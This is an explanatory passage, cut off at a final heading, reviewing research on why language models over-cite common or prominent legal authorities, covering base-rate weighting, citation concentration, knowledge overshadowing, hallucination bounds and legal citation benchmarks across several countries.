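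If a model gives the base rate its full weight but the facts only 0.3 of theirs, a ratio of 1,000 shrinks to 1,000^0.3, or about 8. The odds on B are then 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, so the model cites A even though B is almost certainly right. The table shows how the result changes with β when α is 1.

| Weight on the facts (β) | Probability of B, facts 5 times likelier under B | Probability of B, facts 1,000 times likelier under B | How much likelier the facts must be before B wins |
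|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 99% | 9 times |
| 0.48 | 19% | 76% | about 95 times |
| 0.3 | 15% | 47% | about 1,500 times |

A model relies too much on frequency when α is greater than β, because it prefers B only when β times the logarithm of the evidence ratio is more than α times the logarithm of 9. If both weights were 0.3, the model would put B at about 80% instead of 99%, which is too low, but it would cite the same law as a perfect reasoner. Economists usually compare α with 1 instead. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes an α below 1 as base-rate neglect and an α above 1 as over-weighting the prior (the starting probability). By that standard, the model in the example weights the base rate correctly, since its α is exactly 1, even though it cites the wrong law.

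People often err in the opposite direction. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants judged a success rate from a series of trials. On average, they gave too little weight to the base rate (estimated α = 0.681) and too much to the evidence in front of them (estimated β = 2.196). A lawyer with the same habit would be too quick to think that an unusual law applies because a client's facts are unusual.

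The value of 0.3 has some empirical support for language models. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of alternatives before and after a piece of evidence. One pair was William Shakespeare and Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author, and the evidence was that the speaker likes social observers. In every model tested, evidence shifted the log-odds by less than Bayes' theorem requires. In the ten models with tabulated results, the shift was 0.295 to 0.482 times the required size. Their method subtracts the starting log-odds in full, which fixes α at 1, so these figures can serve as estimates of β.

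These results come from models that had at most about 15 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and had only been through pretraining, and none of the topics was legal, so they are not estimates of how a current chatbot weighs legal facts. Larger models generally came closer to 1. Imran and colleagues do not know why the models moved too little, but the shortfall was greater when the evidence was an unlikely piece of text, so it may partly reflect the wording of the test. The results do show that a model can respond to evidence in the right direction, as these did about 64% to 76% of the time, and still respond too weakly.

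### A base rate that is wrong to begin with

A model can also weigh the facts correctly but start from the wrong base rate, using how often people mention a law instead of how often the law is right. Suppose law A is right nine times as often as law B but appears 99 times as often in the training text. If the facts of a case are 50 times as likely under B, the probability that B is right is 85%. A model that starts from the 99-to-1 ratio puts it at 34% and cites A.

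*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found something similar outside law. Two models initially gave a higher probability than people did that a man was a pilot, and this raised their final judgements too. The paper compared the models with human opinion, not with counts of training text, so the cause of the higher starting probability is unknown.

A model's answers about a single pair of laws can't show whether it has an inflated base rate or gives too much weight to a correct one. Starting odds of 1 to 99 have the same effect as odds of 1 to 9 with an α of about 2.1. To tell the two apart, researchers would need many pairs, including some where the less famous law has the higher base rate. In those pairs, a model that over-weights a correct base rate would still favour the law that is usually right, while a model with an inflated base rate would favour the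 law that people write about most.

### When the base rate should stop mattering

Unlike most evidence, a single legal fact often settles which rule applies. Once a question names the Department of Veterans Affairs as the defendant, it no longer matters that the 30-day deadline is usually right. Base rates are useful when the question omits a fact, describes it ambiguously or depends on a point the courts have not settled. So a model may be reasoning well when it cites the usual rule for an incomplete question, but not when the question has stated a fact that rules it out.

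Even when a question is incomplete, naming the most likely law may not be the best response. If the facts given are five times as likely under B, A is right 64% of the time. Demir's illustrative penalty for wrong citations would require 91%, so even the original 90% falls just short. The better answer explains that the choice between A and B depends on a missing fact, and asks for it.

### How concentrated human citation is

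A model could cite a few authorities repeatedly simply because lawyers do. Mahari (2021), in *AutoLAW*, collected 1.7 million American federal opinions and found 1.5 million different passages that judges had quoted from earlier cases. The 5,000 most cited passages, less than 0.5% of the total, received 19% of all passage citations. Citations are uneven even among popular passages. In a similar, later collection described in *GuRE* (2025), the top 100 of 10,000 passages account for about 17% of the data.

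Citations are unevenly distributed in other legal systems too. Ten of the 58 binding precedents of Brazil's Supreme Court receive about 76% of the citations to the set, according to *LegalVis* (2022). Of the 15,729 European Court of Human Rights judgments in *ECtHR-PCR* (2024), about 6,000 had no citations from other cases and about 1,700 had exactly one.

Much of this concentration of citations is legitimate. American judges recite the same standard whenever a party asks them to decide a case without a trial, and it applies each time. A model that wrote federal opinions and concentrated its citations as much as the judges do would not be showing a bias towards familiar law. To find such a bias, researchers have to compare the model's citations with those of a person citing for the same purpose.

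Mahari also trained a small language model to predict which of the 5,000 passages a judge had quoted, given the surrounding text. Because Mahari supplied the training examples, the frequency of each passage is known exactly, which is rare. The model's precision (the share of its predictions that were right) was 72% with each passage weighted by how often it occurs, but 58% with all passages counted equally, so it did better on the common ones. This is direct evidence that how often a legal passage appears in training examples affects how well a model predicts it. However, Mahari measured agreement with the judge and did not test whether the model chose a common passage when a rare one applied.

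### What models cite in science

The closest direct measurement of whether models favour well-known sources more than people do comes from a study of citations in research papers. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) used 166 machine learning papers from four leading conferences, all of which first appeared online after GPT-4's training cutoff. The researchers gave GPT-4 each paper's abstract and introduction with the citations replaced by anonymous markers, and asked it to suggest a reference for each marker without looking anything up. They ran the task five times and compared the suggestions with the 3,066 real references.

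About 64% of the suggestions matched a paper that exists. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' own references. The gap remained after controls for year of publication, venue, number of authors and title length, and results were similar with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. But more than half of the real papers suggested were absent from the paper's own reference list and had citation links to its references or to other suggestions, which would be unlikely if subject matter had played no part in the choice. Both subject matter and popularity seem to have influenced the suggestions.

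In a larger study across all fields of research, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of 10,000 papers. They asked it for as many references as each paper had, 274,951 in all. Between 40% and 50% of the suggested references existed. About 90% of those were among the 10% most cited papers of their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

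Both studies could measure citation counts only for suggestions that exist, so they can't fully separate how a paper's fame affects what the model can recall from how it affects what the model chooses to suggest. If the model gave the wrong title for an obscure paper, the suggestion counted as a fabrication and was excluded, which left the more famous papers in the comparison. The larger study, by Algaba and colleagues, partly addresses this problem. For each paper, they compared the suggestions that existed with an equal number of its most cited real references, and the suggestions still had higher citation counts. The excluded fabrications therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, but this result doesn't show that the model could have recalled a less famous alternative and still suggested the famous paper.

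More recent models also favour highly cited works, though not for every kind of citation. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed single sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models write replacements with the same number of references. The works the models chose had up to about 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose (3.6 times for GPT-5.1). The gap was largest for sentences that cite a work to support a claim. It was much smaller for sentences that criticise a work or contrast it with the author's own, and there two of the models chose works with fewer citations than people did. Most legal citations support a claim, so if the pattern carried over to law, it would affect the citations that matter most.

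Models' preference for famous scientific papers may or may not carry over to law. A scientist can often choose among many acceptable references, so picking a more famous one is not an error, and none of these studies measured how often a model was wrong to do so. In law, usually one rule governs, and a court can have a duty to follow a particular decision. A Supreme Court decision also has more citations than a trial court's partly because it binds more courts, so a model that prefers it may be following the hierarchy of courts correctly.

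The comparison with humans may also exaggerate the gap in science. Liu and colleagues found that 7% to 10% of researchers' citations are to their own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of the models' citations. Many of those papers are presumably not famous, and they lower the human average for reasons that don't apply to legal research.

All these studies use citation count as a proxy for how often a work appears in the training data. In the machine learning study, Algaba and colleagues consider it plausible that frequent mention in the training data causes the bias, but they leave the question open.

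### An experiment for law

To test whether models cite a law because it applies or because it is common, an experiment could vary whether the law applies independently of how common it is. It would use matched pairs of questions in which law A, which is common, governs one question and law B, which is rare, governs the other. The two questions about appeal deadlines are such a pair if the 30-day rule is the more common one. Researchers can record how often the model cites each law on each question, so each pair covers all four combinations of common or rare and governing or not.

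The table gives the predictions for the earlier example, in which A is right nine times as often as B. They assume that the facts favour the governing law by 1,000 to 1, that training frequency matches the base rate, and that the model cites each law with the probability it assigns to that law.

| Law that governs | Law the model cites | Facts only (α = 0, β = 1) | Frequency only (α = 1, β = 0) | Both at full weight (α = 1, β = 1) | Facts under-weighted (α = 1, β = 0.3) |
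|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (common) | A | 99.9% | 90% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| A (common) | B | 0.1% | 10% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| B (rare) | A | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 53% |
| B (rare) | B | 99.9% | 10% | 99% | 47% |

If models cite laws because the laws apply, errors should be equally rare in both versions of a question. If models cite laws because the laws are common, they should give the same answer to both versions. A model that gives the facts too little weight would change its answer some of the time, and in almost all its errors it would cite the more common law where the rarer one governs. All four models would score at least 90% on a test that included only questions governed by the more common law.

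The researchers should ask each question many times, because a single answer can't show whether the model gives it 53% or 90% of the time. They should also vary how clearly the question states the decisive fact. A question might name the Department of Veterans Affairs, refer to "the VA", or mention only a clinic for veterans, which could be private. A model can reasonably fall back on the 30-day rule when the question mentions only the clinic. If it still does so when the question names the department, it is relying too much on how common the rule is.

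Several other explanations would produce the same errors, and the design has to exclude them:

- The model may not know law B. Direct questions about B's content and conditions, asked separately, would show this, and the researchers could then restrict the main comparison to laws that the model knows.
- The model may be bad at noticing the fact, whichever laws are involved. Pairs in which both laws are equally common would reveal that, because the errors would remain even though neither law is more familiar.
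- Rare laws are often exceptions to common ones, and exceptions are harder to apply. The 60-day deadline is one. Some pairs should therefore use two laws of the same form, such as equivalent statutes in a large state and a small one, with the state as the only fact that changes.

A further version would borrow from He's study of author names. The model would receive the full text of both provisions, once with their real names and once with neutral labels such as "Provision 1" and "Provision 2". What the model already knows about the provisions would matter much less, since both texts are in the input. If it correctly chose the rare provision under neutral labels but switched to the famous one with the real names, the names would be influencing the choice. Finding no difference would not rule out familiarity, because a model may recognise a famous provision from its wording alone.

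The experiment would also need an estimate of how often each law appears in the model's training text. If that text is published, researchers could count the mentions directly. Otherwise they would have to use the law's prominence, which is an imprecise measure of its frequency in training. Random errors in that measure would tend to make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is, so finding a weak effect would be less informative than finding a strong one.

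## Why models know prominent authorities better than obscure ones

A model might fail many of the matched pairs proposed above only because it never learned the rarer law. Researchers have found several reasons why a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in training. They worked with trivia, invented data and general text, so only studies of cases and statutes can show whether legal authorities follow the same pattern.

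### Learning by repetition

Each time a fact appears in pretraining, the model's weights change slightly, but later text on other subjects can partly undo a single change. Repetition makes the model retain the fact, and because the wording varies between repetitions, the model also learns to recall it from differently phrased questions.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured this effect using factual question sets such as TriviaQA. For each question, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count, and the paper reports both correlational and causal evidence for the link. Larger models recalled more of the rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training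 data. Letting models retrieve relevant documents reduced the problem.

The researchers counted documents that contain a pair of facts, not a single name. The difference matters in law because thousands of opinions may list a case in a string of citations without mentioning who wrote it or what it held. That case would be very prominent in the citation network, but a model might know little about it beyond its name and page number.

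### Facts that appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, deals with arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from a pattern. In law, the page on which a reported case begins is another example. The paper defines the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, leaving out examples where the answer is "I don't know".

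Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed from the number of items that appear in it only once. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of arbitrary facts, and 200 of them occur only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 do not contain it, because only the statements that occur once have no other copy. So about 20% of the next statements from the same source should also be new. A model that answers questions about those new facts has to guess, and most of its guesses will be wrong.

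An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), gives a lower limit:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match reality, so about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. With a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points, and the third is tiny if H is much larger than F. A perfectly calibrated model in the example would therefore hallucinate at least about 19% of the time. *Innovation* (2026), which extends the theory, restates a stronger result: if unseen statements are all about equally likely to be true, a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the share of facts it has not seen.

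A model could avoid these errors by admitting ignorance, but standard training and evaluation reward guessing, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains.

The theory does not imply that invented cases like *Varghese* are inevitable. The 2023 paper notes that few academic articles are likely to be missing from the training text, so the statistics do not force a model to invent reference titles. The same is probably true of most published court decisions, whose names appear in the decision itself, in databases and in later opinions. The theory fits small details better, such as a minor regulation's commencement date that appears in only one training document. It also does not predict which wrong answer a model will give, so it cannot explain why a model would cite a famous law in place of an obscure one.

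### When a common fact crowds out a rare one

A model may have learned a rare fact and still give a common one instead. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", which begin with the same word but end differently depending on the second. If "Happy New Year" is far more common in training, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

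To test this, they trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens with the same structure. The common kind of sequence outnumbered the rare kind by a ratio P, which they set at values from 2 to 100. They then measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it answered the common prompt correctly. This relative error rate R followed the formula

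R = a × log(P/P₀)

where a and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as many errors as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors also rose when the distinguishing part was short compared with the text the two prompts shared.

Every training sequence was correct, and the distinguishing token always settled the answer, so a model that made full use of that token would have made no errors at any ratio. The base rate in the Bayesian formula above should have stopped mattering, but it didn't. Because the researchers set the ratios themselves, this is strong evidence that frequency alone can override a decisive fact. The question about the Department of Veterans Affairs is similar because the deciding fact, the department's name, takes up only a few words in a question that otherwise looks like any other about a civil appeal.

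Zhang and colleagues also trained existing models further on artificial facts written in ordinary language. The formula from the random sequences predicted these models' error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%. The researchers found a similar pattern in OLMo, a model whose public training text let them count how often facts appeared. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much the same team, found that errors grow with the imbalance between common and rare conditions.

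This effect can occur even when the omitted fact is common. A model may have learned the 60-day deadline from thousands of documents and still give a 30-day deadline because it appears in many more.

The team's remedy is further evidence that a model can hold information about the rarer answer without giving that answer. The method runs the model twice, once with the neglected word hidden, and then favours the answers that the word makes more likely. On the team's own test set, it raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 21.6% to 49.5%. This took no further training, so the model must already have held information about many of the answers it had been getting wrong.

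None of this material concerned law, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. Up to that size, larger models made more of these errors. By contrast, Imran and colleagues found in their work on belief updating that larger models generally came closer to Bayes' theorem. The two experiments differ too much to show which trend would hold for a current model given a legal question.

### Falling back on frequent tokens

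*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) looked inside models for parts that control how confident their predictions are. Its baseline is the token frequency distribution, which records how common each token is in text generally. The researchers measured how far a model's prediction p is from this baseline u with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p, u) = Σ p(t) × log[p(t)/u(t)]

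The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two distributions are identical. D tended to shrink as a model became less confident, meaning that its predictions became more like the baseline. The researchers traced part of this effect to particular neurons (small computing units in the network) that move the prediction towards or away from the baseline. They found such neurons in several small models, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

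Falling back on the baseline is sensible when a model has no better information. But an authority whose name is made of common tokens is not necessarily common itself. An obscure case, such as a state prosecution of someone called Smith, may have a name made entirely of common tokens, while a landmark case may have an unusual name. The paper covers single tokens in general text, so it is only weak evidence about how a model chooses between whole citations.

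### American cases by court, prominence and age

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, was the first large study of legal recall. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of American federal courts: the district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They then put more than 800,000 queries to four older models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2.

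The queries covered 14 types of question. The simplest were about whether a case exists, which court decided it, its citation and who wrote the majority opinion. Harder ones were about whether the court affirmed or reversed, a quotation from the opinion, what authority the opinion cites, and when a later court overruled the case. The hardest were about whether two cases agree, and about a case's facts, procedural posture, later history, core legal question and central holding.

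Dahl and colleagues checked the first nine types against existing records. They had no answer key for the last five, so they asked each question twice with some randomness switched on and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, but a model can repeat a mistake, so this method gives only a minimum error rate. On the first nine types, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

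The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Dahl and colleagues ranked the Supreme Court cases by percentile of prominence, measured by PageRank. Hallucinations became less common as prominence rose, and in every model but Llama 2 they dropped sharply at around the 90th percentile. That drop could be an effect of the percentile scale rather than a sign that models treat landmark cases differently. Citations are so concentrated that the gap in raw counts between the 90th and 99th percentiles may be much larger than the gap between the 50th and 59th. Hallucinations could therefore fall steadily as mentions increase but appear to drop suddenly when plotted against percentiles.

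Hallucination rates also varied with the age of the case, with the lowest rates for cases from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice, and the highest for the oldest and newest cases. Commentators had had little time to write about the newest cases, so these may have appeared less often in training text. That could explain the models' weak results on them, but Dahl and colleagues did not count mentions in training text.

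Nearly all these questions name a case and ask for a fact about it, so they test a model's knowledge of authorities rather than its choice of which to cite. The authorship question comes closer to testing choice, because a model that can't recall who wrote an opinion has to pick a name. Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion, far more often than he had written the sampled opinions. PaLM 2 favored Justice John McLean, who is better known for dissents, including one in *Dred Scott*. Story's fame may explain Llama 2's answers, but fame explains PaLM 2's less well, because a reputation for dissents is a reason not to name McLean as the author of a majority opinion.

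All four models were also overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.7 percentage points for PaLM 2 and 19 for GPT-4, though GPT-4 was right more often. The theory about facts seen once gives its clearest predictions for calibrated models, so it cannot give precise error rates for overconfident ones.

### The same legal problem in three cities

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, compared how well GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recalled the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 problems from posts on a Reddit legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic, and removed any detail that revealed the place. They then told the models that each problem had arisen in one of the three cities, and asked for an answer, a precise legal reference and a summary of the provision.

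Each model answered each question ten times, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer, which left 900 answers to assess. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. A summary counted as a minor hallucination if it was accurate in most essentials but had a small error, such as a slightly wrong subsection number. Summaries with worse errors counted as major hallucinations.

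| City | All hallucinations | Major hallucinations | All, housing | All, employment | Different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 55% | 43% | 37 |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% | 48% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 79% | 41% | 62 |

The models cited a nonexistent law in only 0.5% of their answers. Their other errors were in the summary or the section number.

Results differed widely by subject, which the overall ranking does not show. On employment, answers about Sydney were slightly better than those about Los Angeles. Employment law in Australia is mostly national, and the models' summaries of the Fair Work Act, the main national statute, were wrong 39% of the time. The states make tenancy law, and all 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales contained a hallucination.

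Curran and colleagues suggest that the web contains more text about the laws of larger jurisdictions, but they had no access to the training data and do not claim to have found the cause. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million. Place is only a proxy for how often a law appears in the training data, and population is a rough one. England and Wales have far more people than California, yet London had the higher error rate. California also gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which may make that law easier to learn or cite.

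The tenancy answers also show that models can cite a law without knowing its contents well. The models cited the state tenancy statute almost as often as the Fair Work Act (32 times against 33), although they could not describe the statute's provisions accurately. Their poor recall evidently did not lead them to cite a more famous law instead. The researchers did not score whether each cited law governed the problem, so the pattern is suggestive but does not measure applicability.

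### Recovering the authorities in a real opinion

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tests 21 models, without search, on 23,646 items built from 1,000 American court opinions of the past decade. In the main task, a model reads a lawyer's question based on an opinion and tries to name the authorities that the court cited. In a second task, the model sees some of these authorities and tries to name the rest.

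The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100 on the first task and 6.35 on the second. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list) with recall (the share of the court's list that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a court cited 20 cases and a model names five, one of which the court cited. Precision is 20%, recall is 5% and F1 is 8%, which is above the best model's average. Scores are low partly because the lists of cases to match are long, and the limit of 400 tokens per answer makes high recall harder. A model also gets no credit for a suitable case that the court did not cite. So an F1 below 7% does not mean that 93% of the model's citations were false or legally wrong.

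Model size and legal training helped only a little. On the first task, Llama 3.1 scored 3.82 with 70 billion parameters and 1.47 with 8 billion. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, scored 3.77, though it was the best of all the models at spotting errors in citations supplied in the question. Citation hallucinations have also not fallen steadily across generations of ChatGPT.

In 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers named a specific authority instead of declining to answer. When Chen and colleagues told three open models not to guess, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters declined 37% of the time, up from zero, and Qwen3-14B declined 30% of the time, up from 10%, but correct answers stayed near zero.

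The higher scores for matching a set of facts to its source case can be misleading, because the marking scheme gives two points out of five for naming a wrong case. A model that was wrong every time could therefore score 40 out of 100. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44, and only GPT-5 mini, at 74, scored well above 40.

Chen and colleagues did not measure how often each authority appears in training data or in other opinions, so the low scores do not show that obscurity is the cause. Their answer lists would allow a partial test of whether models find mainly the prominent authorities, by comparing how often the models find each one with how often other courts cite it. One list, for a car search in New Jersey, mixes US Supreme Court decisions with many from the state's own courts. The 21 models also predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may have better recall.

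### Chinese statutes

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested recall of statutes instead of cases in *CLAW*. They collected all 306 Chinese national statutes, with their earlier versions, and divided them into 64,849 entries. In one task, a model receives the text of a provision and the name and year of its statute, and has to give the article number. That number is close to arbitrary, because it can't be worked out from the provision's wording.

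The best of ten models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. On average, the models were about a third as accurate when they also had to name the exact paragraph. Models from Chinese companies took the top four places, which would make sense if they had seen Chinese statutes more often, but Qwen2.5-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored only 24.1%. Xu and colleagues suggest that repetition in the training data may matter more than size, but they did not count the repetitions. Some scores also reflect caution, as OpenAI's o1 often declined to answer.

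The same ten models analysed 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had published as guidance for other courts, and another model marked their reasoning against the court's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, although it had trailed the leading Chinese models in recall, while Doubao, which had the best recall, came seventh. Across the ten models, recall of article numbers and quality of reasoning correlated at 0.61. Recalling statutes by number seems to help, but a model can do so and still reason badly about which statute matters.

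### Australian citations and local training

In *Evaluating LLM-based Approaches to Legal Citation Prediction*, Han, Burgess and Shareghi (2024) controlled part of the models' training and knew how often each case appeared in it, which is uncommon in legal studies. They collected 55,005 passages from New South Wales decisions, each passage citing one of 18,677 cases. They removed the citations and asked models to restore them, keeping 1,000 for testing and using the rest for training.

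Existing models rarely named the right case. Even with a description of why the judge had cited it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 15.5% of the time and GPT-4o 0.1%. Training on the task raised the accuracy of SaulLM-7B, the smaller version of the legal model in *LegalCiteBench*, from 0% to 51.7%, even without the description.

The trained model did much better on frequently cited cases. It was right every time for cases with more than 100 citations in the dataset, but less than 40% of the time for those with 20 or fewer. Of all the cases, 54% were cited only once, and they account for about 10,000 of the 55,005 passages. So by Turing's estimate, about 18% of further citations of this kind would be to cases outside the dataset. If the test citations are typical, a similar share of them are to cases that the task training never mentioned, and only earlier training could have helped the model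 with those.

Like Mahari's results on American passages, these figures do not show whether the model overused the common cases. Naming a leading case whenever it was unsure would produce the same pattern, because the model would be right whenever that case was the answer and wrong whenever the answer was a rarer one.

Han and colleagues also tested the effect of training on local law. Some models were trained on 0.5 billion tokens of Australian legal text before the task training, while SaulLM had been trained on 94 billion tokens of legal text from many countries.

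| Base model | Extra legal text before task training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | None | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.5 billion tokens, Australian | 50.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 94 billion tokens, mixed (SaulLM) | 51.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.5 billion tokens, Australian | 52.0% |

Training on local text raised Llama's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. Mistral did as well with a small amount of Australian law as with nearly 200 times as much mixed law, so the text's relevance seems to matter more than its volume. But both gains are small compared with the effect of training on the task itself. Training on text about a country's cases is apparently not enough to teach a model when judges cite them.

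Retrieval did not clearly do better. The best system searched for five candidate cases, used a trained model to pick one, and was right 52.1% of the time. The search worked best when its index described each case by the reasons judges gave for citing it. A case with many citations has many such descriptions, so this kind of index can favour prominent cases even when the model does not.

### Whether prominence is the cause

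Because cases do not become famous at random, famous cases differ from obscure ones in ways that could affect how well models recall them, regardless of how often they are mentioned.

Questions about some authorities are easier to answer. When Dahl and colleagues asked models which court had decided a case, they included the case's citation, which names the series of reports. Only Supreme Court decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*, so a model could answer from the citation alone. A citation to the *Federal Reporter* leaves 13 possible courts, and one to the *Federal Supplement* leaves 94. This difference in difficulty explains part of the gap between court levels on that question, but it cannot explain the effect of prominence within the Supreme Court, where every case comes from the same court.

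Prominent cases are also better documented. Textbooks, encyclopedias and student guides state their holdings in a sentence or two, and a model may learn more from ten clear summaries than from a thousand bare citations. It is unclear whether frequent citation itself causes models to know a case better. Courts may cite a decision often because it states a simple rule clearly, and such a rule is also easier for a model to learn.

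The D.C. Circuit is an exception to the general pattern. Lawyers generally regard it as the most influential federal appeals court, but the models did worse on its cases than on those of any other. This may be because a court can owe its influence to a few decisions, while Dahl and colleagues sampled at random from all of a court's cases. The D.C. Circuit's cases may also be harder to answer questions about, since many concern the technical decisions of federal agencies.

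Frequency probably accounts for some of the difference, because errors followed when Zhang and colleagues directly changed the ratios in experiments outside law. Those experiments cannot show how much of the difference in law is due to frequency. The Australian training experiment comes closest to testing this on legal material, but it added a whole body of law at once and did not vary how often the model saw each case.

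A better test would start with an open model and several hundred real but obscure provisions. Researchers would randomly assign each provision to appear once, ten times or a hundred times in additional training text, using the same mix of statutes, summaries and commentary for all of them. Random assignment would separate the effect of frequency from the effects of clarity and importance. Researchers would then ask the model about each provision's rule, scope and dates to measure how much repetition improves recall. They would also ask questions that none of the provisions governs. Unlike a study of recall, this would show whether the model starts to cite a law wrongly just because it has seen it a hundred times.

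## When a familiar law is cited in place of the one that governs

A model might answer questions about the GDPR more accurately than questions about a Saudi law, yet still cite the Saudi law whenever it applies. Researchers therefore have to record which law or standard a model wrongly cites, as well as how often it is wrong, to see whether familiar laws replace the ones that govern. If familiarity causes the errors, they should cluster on well-known provisions or on the laws of well-known countries.

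### The GDPR and its Saudi counterpart

For *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Noura Alrajeh wrote 120 questions, half about the GDPR and half about Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, and asked each one in English and in Arabic. For each law, 24 questions ask which article covers a subject, such as sending data abroad. Another 18 name an article and ask whether it covers a given subject, and half of those name the wrong article. The other 18 ask about rules that the law does not contain, so the right answer is that no such article exists. The instructions told the models to answer only from the law in question, and always allowed them to reply that there was no such article or that they were unsure.

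Alrajeh tested three free-to-use models but, because of usage limits, collected only 372 of the planned 720 answers. The questions ran in random order, so the missing answers should not favour either law, but some figures rest on very few answers.

| Model | Answers collected | Right article named, GDPR | Right article named, Saudi law | Accuracy on all English questions | Accuracy on all Arabic questions |
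|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 100% | 13% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 94% | 7% | 55% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 100% | 40% | 76% | 65% |

Gemini's 40% probably comes from about ten answers. The language of the question made no consistent difference. Two models did somewhat better in English and one in Arabic, and the models invented an article for about 30% of the traps in both languages. Weak Arabic therefore can't explain the gap between the two laws. Alrajeh attributes the gap to how much text about each law the models saw in training, which is plausible, but nobody has measured this.

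The models also gave their fabricated citations high confidence ratings, averaging 0.91 compared with 0.95 for correct answers. A user therefore could not have spotted the bad citations by asking the model for a confidence rating.

### Two articles that attract wrong citations

Of the 90 fabricated citations that Alrajeh counted, 82 were to the Saudi law. The models wrongly cited its Article 13, on what an organisation must tell people about its use of their data, 12 times, and its Article 7, on making consent a condition of a service, 10 times. Some of these citations came in answers to trap questions that had no right article. Alrajeh calls these two articles *attractor provisions*, meaning provisions that a model cites wrongly across many unrelated questions.

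The Saudi law has 42 articles in force. If the models had spread their 82 wrong citations evenly across them, each article would have received about two. Articles 13 and 7 together received 22, or 27% of the total.

Familiarity would produce this pattern. Almost any guide to a privacy law discusses notices and consent, so Articles 13 and 7 may well be the ones that appear most often in models' training text. But nobody has counted how often they appear there, or even how often Saudi lawyers cite them, so this explanation is untested here.

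Resemblance is another possible explanation. Many questions about personal data involve telling people something or getting their agreement, so these two articles are at least loosely related to many of them. Resemblance may also explain the false citation of *Perconti*, which was not a landmark case.

The GDPR may also have contributed. Its Article 13 covers the information that organisations must give people, and its Article 7 sets conditions for consent, so both attractors have the same number and general subject in the two laws. A model that had learned from thousands of European documents that Article 13 is about information could easily reproduce that number for a question about the Saudi law. In that case the attraction would come from familiarity with the wrong law. Repeating the test on a privacy law that numbers these subjects differently would help to show whether this happened.

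The models' other mistakes suggest that their citations did depend on the question. On questions that had a right answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one, and the most common error was being off by one. A wrong article picked at random would be that close only about 15% of the time. The models could evidently locate each subject roughly within the Saudi law, which they would not need to do if they just cited the most common articles.

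### GDPR numbers that never appeared

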